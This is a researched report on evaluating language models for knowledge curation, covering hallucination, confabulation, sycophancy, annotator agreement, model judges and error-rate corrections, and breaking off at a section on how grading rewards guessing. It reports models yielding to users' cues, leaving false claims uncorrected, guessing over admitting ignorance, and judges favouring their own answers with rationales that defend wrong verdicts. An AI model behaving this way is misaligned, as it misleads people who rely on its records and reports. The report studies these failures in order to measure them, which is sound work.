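# Evaluating language models for curating knowledge: hallucination, confabulation and sycophancy

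## What it means to curate knowledge with a language model

Curating knowledge means collecting claims from sources, recording who made each claim, and comparing the claims with one another, so that other people can rely on the record without going back to every source. Fact-checkers do this when they trace a politician's figure to the table it came from. Systematic reviewers in medicine do it when they gather every trial of a treatment and copy the results into a common form, and editors of encyclopedias and scientific databases do it routinely. Much of the work is slow and clerical, and people now give a good deal of it to general-purpose language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In the Google DeepMind paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about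 9% of US news articles, and they point to whole encyclopedias built with these models.

In an invented example, a water agency (source A) reports in March that 12 of 40 wells exceed the legal limit for lead. A newspaper (source B) cites the agency and says a third of wells are unsafe. In June, a university team (source C) reports that 9 of 60 wells exceed a stricter limit.

The curator first selects sources, which includes deciding whether B belongs in the record when A's own report is available. Next the curator extracts claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own, such as "In March the water agency reported lead above the legal limit in 12 of 40 wells." The phrase "12 of 40" is too incomplete to check, so it is not a claim. The curator then attributes each claim, which for B means recording both that the newspaper printed it and that the newspaper got it from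 the agency. After that, the curator matches claims by working out which ones concern the same thing.

The curator can record agreement and conflict only after this. A and B rest on the same set of measurements, so they don't count as two sources in agreement. B's reporter also rounded 30% up to a third and changed "above the limit" to "unsafe". C's share is 15%, half of A's, even though C used a stricter limit. Any well that fails the looser limit also fails the stricter one, so if C's team had included A's 40 wells among its 60, and nothing had changed since March, it would have found at least 12 failures, but it found 9. Either the teams tested different wells, or the water or the measurements changed, and none of the documents shows which. The last step is to summarise, and a good summary should keep that uncertainty.

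### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, attributes false output to this design, because predicting likely text often produces accurate statements but sometimes produces inaccurate or inconsistent ones.

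The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they use example answers and ratings to turn that predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The trained parameters hold a great deal of information about the world, which researchers call parametric knowledge. An answer can also draw on the prompt, the text that the user or some software supplies. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use "in-context updating" to mean a model revising its answer in light of that text.

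A model used for curation should take its answers from the prompt. When someone asks what A reported, the model should use A's report, not whatever its parameters hold about lead in wells elsewhere. The usual way to arrange this is retrieval, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt without changing the parameters. Retrieval does not establish which passages are trustworthy. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above the search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

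A text *entails* a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. A's report entails "more than a quarter of the 40 wells exceed the limit". It does not entail "12 wells are unsafe to drink from", because exceeding a legal limit is not the same as being unsafe to drink. Two statements that entail each other mean the same thing, so we can use entailment in both directions to test whether claims that people have worded differently match.

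*Precision* and *recall* measure how good a set of extracted claims is. Suppose careful readers find ten claims in the three documents, and a model returns eight claims, six of them correct. Its precision is the share of its returned claims that are correct, six of eight (75%). Its recall is the share of the correct claims that it returned, six of ten (60%). A model can raise its precision by returning only the safest claims, so precision and recall are not very informative separately.

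### Hallucination, confabulation and sycophancy

From here on, "hallucination" means content that a model presents as fact although it is false or the source does not support it. A model that answers "I don't know" has therefore not hallucinated. Researchers do not always make this distinction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

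Researchers use "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random choice of tokens. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist through every rephrasing, change of instruction and sampling setting they try. If some rewording or rerun corrects an error, they call it a "semantic illusion", so they would not call the sotorasib error a confabulation. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. NIST uses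 "confabulation" for everything that others call hallucination, and notes that some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

From here on, this report uses "confabulation" as Farquhar and colleagues do, to mean an arbitrary hallucination, one that changes when the question is repeated. One reason for this choice is that a curator can look for such errors without an answer key, by asking again and comparing the answers, whereas the test that Kim and colleagues propose requires knowing the right answer beforehand. The two definitions also overlap, since a model that confidently gives a new wrong answer every time confabulates under both. But some errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulation fall outside this definition and still occur. A model that learned a common misconception in training may repeat it on every run, so a stable answer isn't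 necessarily correct.

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want without good new evidence. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the definition that caught on among researchers comes from Sharma and colleagues, who described a tendency to favor responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) require three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model moves toward it, and the reply is less well reasoned as a result, for instance because it omits a correction or caveat that belonged there. By this definition, a reply can be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true.

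That last distinction is hard to maintain. Shapira and colleagues added a false claim to factual questions that four frontier models could otherwise answer, and varied the claim's source. The models followed the claim far more often when the prompt credited it to an authoritative outside source than when it came from the user. They conclude that sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, in which a model gives a user's unsupported assertion more weight than the evidence warrants. They judge an update by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. This complicates curation, which depends on models updating on the material they are given.

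In the wells example, a hallucination would be an entry such as "the agency closed the 12 wells in April" when no document mentions a closure. Confabulation could appear if someone asked which limit C's team applied. The document describes the limit only as stricter, and a model might answer 5 micrograms per litre on one run, 10 on the next and 3 on another. Sycophancy would occur if a model noted that the limits differ, but then wrote that C confirms A after a user remarked that the university had obviously confirmed the agency's result.

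Another, less obvious failure is correction suppression, in which a model leaves a false statement uncorrected during a routine task although it would correct it if asked. For example, a model told to put B's article into a table copies "a third of wells" without comment, even though it answers no when asked directly whether 12 of 40 is a third.

### Faithful to the source, true of the world

The definition of hallucination above covers failures of factuality or faithfulness, and a statement can fail one test without failing the other. *Factuality* is whether a statement is true, and *faithfulness* is whether it follows from the source that the record names for it. Suppose the agency miscounted and the real number was 11. Then "12 of 40 wells exceed the limit", entered under A's name, is faithful but false. "Lead harms the developing brain", entered as a finding of A's report, is true but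 unfaithful, because the report contains no such finding.

The distinction developed in research on automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. More than 70% of the single-sentence news summaries studied contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. Those systems are long obsolete, so we can infer little about current models from these rates. But the remaining extrinsic hallucinations were true, and such additions still make it hard to count errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a correct answer with a true detail missing from the reference text is a hallucination under a faithfulness rule but not an error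 under a factual one. Two evaluators could therefore report different rates for the same output without either making a mistake.

A true statement added to a record breaks the attribution if the source doesn't contain it. Somebody who opens A's report to check the sentence about the developing brain will not find it, and will reasonably start to doubt the entries that are sound. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) suggests that such additions could make for better summaries, and that may well be right for a casual reader, but a curator has to put faithfulness first. Faithfulness isn't sufficient, though. A faithful copy of B's article still passes on "a third of wells are unsafe", so the curator has to judge whether a claim is true separately from checking who made it.

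### Why an error in a record costs more, and why people want models to do this anyway

Someone who gets a wrong answer in a chat knows what they asked and that a model answered, and can ask again. Most of this is lost when the answer is stored in a record. For example, a model might enter "the agency and the newspaper both found that a third of wells are unsafe". A reviewer counts two independent sources, an encyclopedia editor cites the reviewer, and another model retrieves the encyclopedia article to answer a question about drinking water. By then nobody can see that the figure came from 12 of 40 wells. Marchal and colleagues describe a version of this with no human in the chain, in which an AI agent scrapes a fictional story about a company's coming collapse from social media and reports it, and other systems take in the report and spread it further. They also worry about agents producing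 material that looks like several independent sources, which creates a false impression of consensus.

The case for using models rests mostly on how cheaply they can check sources. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several tools. One of them, provenance tracing, is close to curation. It splits documents into single claims, marks which are new and which repeat a citation, follows the citations back, and looks for circular ones. Human curators rarely have time to do this for everything they read. For a related tool that flags misleading passages, Forethought estimated five model calls per sentence and about 3 million tokens for an hour of reading, which would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps hundreds, at December 2025 prices. This is a lot for one casual reader but very little for a reference work that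 thousands consult. A reader commenting on Forethought's follow-up essay argued that AI adds a huge supply of clerical checking and tracing more than it adds new insight.

Nobody should hand over that work without knowing how a given model behaves. Forethought also proposed "epistemic virtue evals", an open set of tests for properties such as calibration (whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy), clarity and resistance to sycophancy. The sycophancy tests would reverse the user's apparent opinion in an otherwise identical question and check whether the answer changes. In "pedantic mode", the proposal most relevant to curation, an evaluator lists every claim that a careful reader could fairly attribute to the model's text, scores each against the sources, and deducts marks for wording that someone could read as false. "A third of wells are unsafe" would score badly because a careful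 reader could take it as a statement about all wells, as an exact fraction and as a verdict on health, none of which A's report supports.

Forethought itself warns, in its sketch of provenance tracing, that errors accumulate as tools build on one another and unreliable models are used repeatedly. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the two biggest risks are that tools may steer people away from the truth undetected, since many fields have no agreed answer to test against, and that an early, mediocre tool may win so much trust that a better one cannot replace it. Marchal and colleagues add that people who stop checking may lose the ability to do it, and they want continued investment in librarians, editors and journalists as keepers of the record. Both groups describe designs and dangers, but neither measured how well a model curates.

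Marchal and colleagues use the term "epistemic AI agent" for a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shapes the information that others rely on. They want such a system to be demonstrably competent, to behave with something like intellectual honesty, and to make falsifiable claims. A claim is falsifiable in their sense if the system lays out its evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would fail, clearly enough for someone to prove it wrong. An entry on the wells that met this standard would state that A and C are compatible only if the teams tested different wells or something changed between March and June. A reader with both lists of wells could then start checking. Marchal and colleagues observe that existing evaluations still largely test only whether a claim traces back to a retrieved text and whether the citation is correct.

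## Building a test set and grading the answers

To measure how well a model curates a particular kind of material, someone has to compare its output with a reference set, which is a collection of items with answers that people have agreed on. Researchers publish many reference sets as benchmarks, but a high score on trivia questions is weak evidence of how well a model will handle reports from water agencies, so a curator usually has to build a small set from their own documents.

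### Writing the rules and choosing the items

The first step is to write the annotation rules, which set out the labels annotators (the people doing the labelling) may use and how to treat awkward cases. For example, the newspaper reported "a third of wells" where the agency found 12 of 40. Careful annotators will disagree about whether this is acceptable rounding or an error. Unless the rules cover such cases, the model's score depends on who did the labelling.

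*Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, told annotators to count an invented claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but to count a wrong answer given with visible hesitation as an ordinary error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, annotators first compared each answer with the reference answers and could consult outside sources only if that didn't settle the matter. Allowing outside sources suits a test of factuality, but a test of faithfulness needs a stricter rule, because an outside source can confirm a claim that doesn't follow from the document the record cites.

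In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) used a rule of this stricter kind for MirageBench, their benchmark of what models make up about their users. They gave each model three facts about an invented person and asked it to write things like a dating profile or a description of the person's home. A claim that went more than one common-sense step beyond the three facts counted against the model, even if the person's full profile, which the model never saw, confirmed it.

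The first draft of a set of grading rules usually misjudges some answers. For *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about audio, researchers compared human labels with a model's labels on a subset of answers, then rewrote any rule that excluded supported answers or accepted unsupported ones. A curator can do the same with a pilot batch, as long as the pilot items are left out of the final score, because the revised rules will fit those items better than they fit others.

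Most of the test set should be a random sample of the material the model will actually work on, because only a random sample shows how often the model will go wrong in practice. But a random sample contains few of the cases that a curator worries about most. If one claim in a hundred rests on a circular citation, 300 random claims will include about three. The test set should therefore also include a batch of deliberately hard cases, such as circular citations, changed units and near-identical studies, with their results reported separately. Combining the two sets of results would make the model look worse than it is, by an amount that depends only on the number of hard cases added. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* uses 900 answers, taken in roughly equal numbers from three sets of questions, and accordingly presents them as a way to compare labelling methods,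 not as an estimate of how common hallucination is.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Two people should then label the items independently. How often they agree shows whether the rules are clear enough to apply, but the raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two annotators check 100 claims against their sources:

| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: unsupported | Total |
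|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supported | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| First annotator: unsupported | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 claims, which sounds good. But both of them call most claims supported, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "supported" 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0% of the time and "unsupported" 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 76%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because the annotators agreed on only 8 of the 20 claims that at least one of them called unsupported. If each had called half the claims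 unsupported, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Published agreement between annotators varies a good deal with the task. The two annotators in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reached 0.81. Those in *Halluscoring 2026*, who had verified answers and supporting evidence, reached between 0.94 and 0.98. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that annotators checked against evidence from the web, agreement was 0.62. A model is unlikely to agree with any one annotator much more than the annotators agree with each other.

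The annotators then have to settle their disagreements. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* kept the first annotator's labels and used the second's to estimate reliability. This takes little work, but it leaves the first annotator's mistakes in the answer key. For a set of a few hundred claims, it is better for the two to discuss each disagreement, with a third person deciding if they can't agree. They should also keep their original labels, because kappa has to be calculated from those. If informed people still disagree about a claim, the curator can mark it as disputed and report scores with and without it.

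Evaluators should hold back part of the finished set until the prompt and model are fixed. People adjust their prompts while they test, and someone who tries twenty prompts on the same claims and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. The held-back part gives a fairer score, but only the first time it is used.

The test items may also have been in the model's training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two sets of questions about images when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no information about the answers, so one plausible explanation is that the model was trained on the questions. *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study on Robust and Fair Evaluation* describes one defence, which is to keep a private bank of questions, continually renew it, and draw a new random sample for each run. A curator can get much the same protection by using recent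 documents and unpublished labels. Another check is to change a figure in a test document, say from 12 wells to 13, and see which number the model reports.

### Verdict scales and the Lenz study

Vague labels can produce disagreement even among people or models that know the same facts. This is the main difficulty in interpreting a study from Lenz, a company that sells fact-checking. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) asked five leading models, all with web search, to judge 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz and to rate their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10. All five gave a usable verdict on 997 claims. On 63% of these, at least one model disagreed with the majority or there was no majority, and on 23%, two of the models gave verdicts at least two steps apart on a five-step scale. Kosta Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, and the company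 has a commercial interest in finding that people shouldn't rely on one chatbot. However, the claims, verdicts and code are public, so anyone can check the counts.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, used the labels "true", "mostly true", "misleading" and "false" without defining them. Readers objected that a statement can be both true and misleading, and that the prompt didn't indicate how wrong a claim had to be to count as "false" rather than "mostly true". If they were right, the study measured how models interpreted the labels as much as how they assessed the claims.

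Version 1.1, from August, partly addresses this. It replaces "misleading" with "mixed" and "mostly false", defines each label in one line, and requires reasoning before the verdict. But a claim with one small mistake could still fit two labels, one defined as "largely accurate with minor caveats" and the other as "both accurate and inaccurate elements". Of the 632 claims with some dissent, 400 had verdicts only one step apart, and I would not read much into those. The other 232 are harder to attribute to wording, and on 34 of them one model's verdict was "true" and another's was "false". We can't tell how much the definitions helped, because the scale, models and claims all changed between versions.

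The study also can't show which models were right, because no human labelled the claims. Each model rated each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may come from a single model's answers varying from run to run. Jordanov and colleagues argue that the 63% is a lower bound on how often at least one model errs, since only one verdict can be the most correct. But that argument assumes sharp boundaries between the labels, which is what is in dispute.

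Version 1.1 still has no option for "cannot be determined". Jordanov and colleagues explain that in early tests some models declined often and others never did, which made their results hard to compare, and that a refusal doesn't help someone who wants a claim checked. They add that a model can express doubt through its confidence score. The difference in how often models decline is a good reason to count refusals separately, but it doesn't seem to justify forbidding them. The confidence scores are a weak substitute, since 76% of them were 9 or 10. All 24 answers with the lowest possible confidence came from Gemini, and every one was a flat "true" or "false". One of the claims the models disagreed on most was that no lossless copy of a certain album exists, which a web search can hardly establish.

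The scale needs at least the options "supported", "contradicted" and "cannot be determined", with a definition and an example of each, and the annotators need the same options as the model. The third option matters more in curation than in a chat, because a forced verdict puts a guess in the record, whereas "The sources do not settle this" shows the next person where to look.

The Lenz study also shows that web search can contaminate a test, independently of training. The researchers tried to block Lenz's own website from the models' searches, but Gemini's search tool had no setting for this under their type of access. Pages from the site turned up in 39 of the 5,000 runs, and in 10 of those runs the page was Lenz's published verdict on the claim being tested. Anyone who tests a model with search on should keep a list of the pages it retrieves.

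### Using a model as the judge

Human labelling is slow, so researchers usually have people label a few hundred items and leave the rest to a model judge. The judge is a language model whose prompt contains the rules, the evidence and the answer to grade, and it returns a label, often with a rationale. Some judges choose the better of two answers, while others grade one answer at a time, which fits curation better. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), the judge splits a model's medical reasoning into single facts, removes near-duplicates, and checks each fact against the case and a human-written explanation to label it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

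Language models used as judges have some well-known biases. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges tended to favour whichever answer came first. Ten of the twelve chose the longer answer more often than people did, and in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human preference 69% of the time, compared with 66% for always giving the most common label. It did much better than that baseline on a measure that gives rare labels equal weight. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better.

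Mikhailov and colleagues also tested two commonly suggested remedies. A majority vote of several judges did no better than the best single judge, and asking for a rationale did not reliably improve agreement with people. Judges often wrote rationales that supported their verdicts even when those verdicts disagreed with the human ones, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the grade is right. Swapping the order of the two answers and grading again does expose the position bias. Grading single claims avoids that bias and probably reduces the advantage of longer answers.

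Researchers disagree about how serious self-preference is. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported it in the GPT-4 era, but a judge that prefers its own answer may be right, or may be guessing between answers it can't tell apart. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 90% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, though a smaller bias remained. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference in four models that revised text to follow instructions with checkable results.

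The finding that worries me most is in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025). Stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but they favoured their own wrong answers more than weaker models favoured theirs. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias. A curator can't rely on a better model to remove it, but can easily choose a judge from a different developer than the model under test.

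### How far judges agree with people

Judges and people agree much more when the judge is given the evidence and only has to decide whether a claim goes beyond it. In MirageBench, the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, classified each claim as grounded in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype, or a fabrication. A person who couldn't see its labels classified 400 of the same claims, and kappa was 0.863. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long data analyses, people regraded 450 answers without seeing the judge's grades, and kappa was 0.862.

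A judge's agreement with human annotators is easier to interpret when we know how well people agree with one another on the same items. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports kappas of 0.80 and 0.86 between the judge and two annotators, and 0.79 between the annotators, so the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison isn't possible for MirageBench because only one person labelled the 400 claims.

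A judge can also have a high kappa and still make most of its errors in one direction. The annotator checked 400 MirageBench claims, 100 from each class that the judge had assigned. The annotator accepted only 6 of the 200 claims that the judge had called stereotypes or fabrications, but rejected 14 of the 100 that it had called reasonable inferences. So the judge was too lenient, and reasonable inferences made up about a third of all the claims in the benchmark. Sun and colleagues report that models went beyond the evidence in 41.6% of claims on average. Applying the annotator's corrections in proportion to the size of each class raises that figure to about 45%.

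Other judges do far worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions over several turns of conversation and detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred. A judge with a good kappa on one task may do poorly on another, so a curator has to test it on the material it will grade.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

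If we know how often the judge errs, we can correct the total even though we can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong. We need two numbers from the human-labelled items. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong claims that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct claims that it passes. The flagged claims consist of the wrong claims that the judge caught and the correct ones that it flagged by mistake:

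flagged rate = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate)

Solving this for the true error rate gives:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of claims, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In a batch of 1,000 claims, about 67 are wrong and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 correct ones, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false alarms. With this judge, the flagged rate is higher than the true error rate when fewer than 20% of claims are wrong, and lower when more are.

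Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, the formula brought the average bias close to zero for all six models in the study.

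A sample balanced by the judge's verdicts can distort estimates of the judge's accuracy. The 450 answers in *LongDS-Bench* consisted of 225 that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed. People found 22 wrong answers among the passes and 9 correct ones among the failures. Within this sample, the judge caught 216 of 238 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 91%. If it passed 90% of answers in ordinary use, with the same error rates among its passes and failures, its sensitivity would be only about 52%, because the wrong answers it passed would make up a larger share of all wrong answers. Estimates from such a sample therefore need to be weighted to match the judge's pass rate in ordinary use.

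The formula can give a negative error rate when the judge flags few claims. If the judge in the example above flagged only 3% of claims, less than its 5% false alarm rate, the corrected error rate would be −2.7%. *Catching One in Five* reports a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, and concludes that without human labels, a zero from such a judge can't put any limit on the true error rate.

The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled items as on the unlabelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments made the same point. The judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, and the researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. None of the checked pairs came from two human reviewers,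 and the researchers say they assumed, without testing, that the rates would also hold for such pairs.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Once people have labelled a few hundred claims, it is often better to report the error rate they found and not use the judge at all. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's results gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for this on Chatbot Arena, though one was on an easier benchmark.

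Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of label. It starts from the human result and adjusts it by how far the labelled sample differs, in the judge's eyes, from the whole collection:

error rate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the whole collection − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose people find errors in 8% of the sampled claims, while the judge flags 12% of the sample but only 10% of the whole collection. The sample probably has a higher error rate than the collection, so the estimate should be lowered. The weight λ (lambda) determines by how much. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (10 − 12) = 7%. The version called PPI++ calculates λ from the data, and λ shrinks towards zero if the judge is poor, so a useless judge barely changes the human estimate.

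If the earlier judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 6.7% of claims are wrong, and people label 400 random claims, the standard formulas let us compare the three methods. An estimate from the human labels alone typically misses the true share of wrong claims by about 1.2 percentage points. If we use the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and then correct its verdicts on an unlimited number of claims, the typical error is 1.6 points. With prediction-powered inference, it is 1.0.

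The labelled claims must be a random sample of the collection. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference goes wrong if errors are more common among the labelled claims than in the rest, for example because someone added the deliberately hard cases. The older correction still works in that case if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups, but claims that are hard for the model are often hard for the judge too.

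A judge's accuracy measured on one model's output may not hold for another's. Suppose models X and Y both get 10% of claims wrong, but Y's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge catches 80% of X's and only half of Y's. If it also wrongly flags 5% of each model's correct claims, it flags 12.5% of X's claims and 9.5% of Y's in total. Correcting both totals with the judge's accuracy on X gives estimated error rates of 10% for X and 6% for Y, so Y looks more accurate only because the judge misses more of its mistakes.

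Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this happening on real exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and their raw verdicts put it 12 or 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened the gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other, and the error margins excluded the true difference. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still indicated that one model was better.

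A curator who compares models should therefore have people label a sample of each model's output, and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model separately. PPI++ works this way. In biology it did put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 5. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

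## Measuring how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance

When a model lacks the answer, it can abstain, by replying "I don't know" or marking the item as undecided, or it can guess. An error rate doesn't show which it does. The difference matters to a curator because someone with the source can fill a blank in a record in a few minutes, whereas an invented figure may go unnoticed for years.

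In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining gives models a statistical tendency to make such errors, and that the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to remove it.

### Why pretraining produces errors

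The mathematical part compares writing statements with a task that sounds easier, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the training text and half drawn at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and proved that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

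err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the erroneous share of the model's output, and errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

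The factor of 2 comes from looking at each kind of sorting mistake. If the model sorts an erroneous statement as valid, it writes that statement with probability greater than 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the sorting errors. If the model sorts valid statements as errors, the argument depends on calibration. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for only a little of that total and errors account for the rest.

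For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is 1%, then at least 18.5% of the birthday statements it writes are errors, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

A model will be bad at telling correct answers from errors when no pattern connects the question with the answer. It can learn spelling patterns from examples, but a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

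Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they help estimate how many facts the model has not seen. Alan Turing found that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text doesn't include. A calibrated model will still name dates for these people about as often as the training text names dates, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but their analysis didn't include prompts or the option of abstaining.

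The rule of thumb is reliable only for very large training sets. The full theorem subtracts three terms: δ, a small term that depends on the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is 11.8 percentage points, so even if δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday example falls from 20% to less than 8%. With a billion examples, it is about 19%.

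Facts that appear only once in the training data also don't explain every well-known hallucination. Books and papers usually appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists, yet models have been notorious for inventing references, though the problem is shrinking. In the later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause is poor representation, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

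### What the bound does not show

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that language models don't have to hallucinate, because they can abstain. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem allows for such a program because the program abstains far more often than abstentions appear in the training text, which makes its δ large. The bound therefore constrains a model fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities follow the training text. Post-training can move those probabilities away from the text, so that the model abstains instead of making these errors.

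The bound is also useless for some of a curator's questions. If a model can only label a claim "supported" or "unsupported", there is one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side is never above zero. A separate theorem covers multiple choice. The theory also treats all errors alike, so a birthday that is wrong by a day counts the same as one wrong by six months.

### How grading rewards guessing

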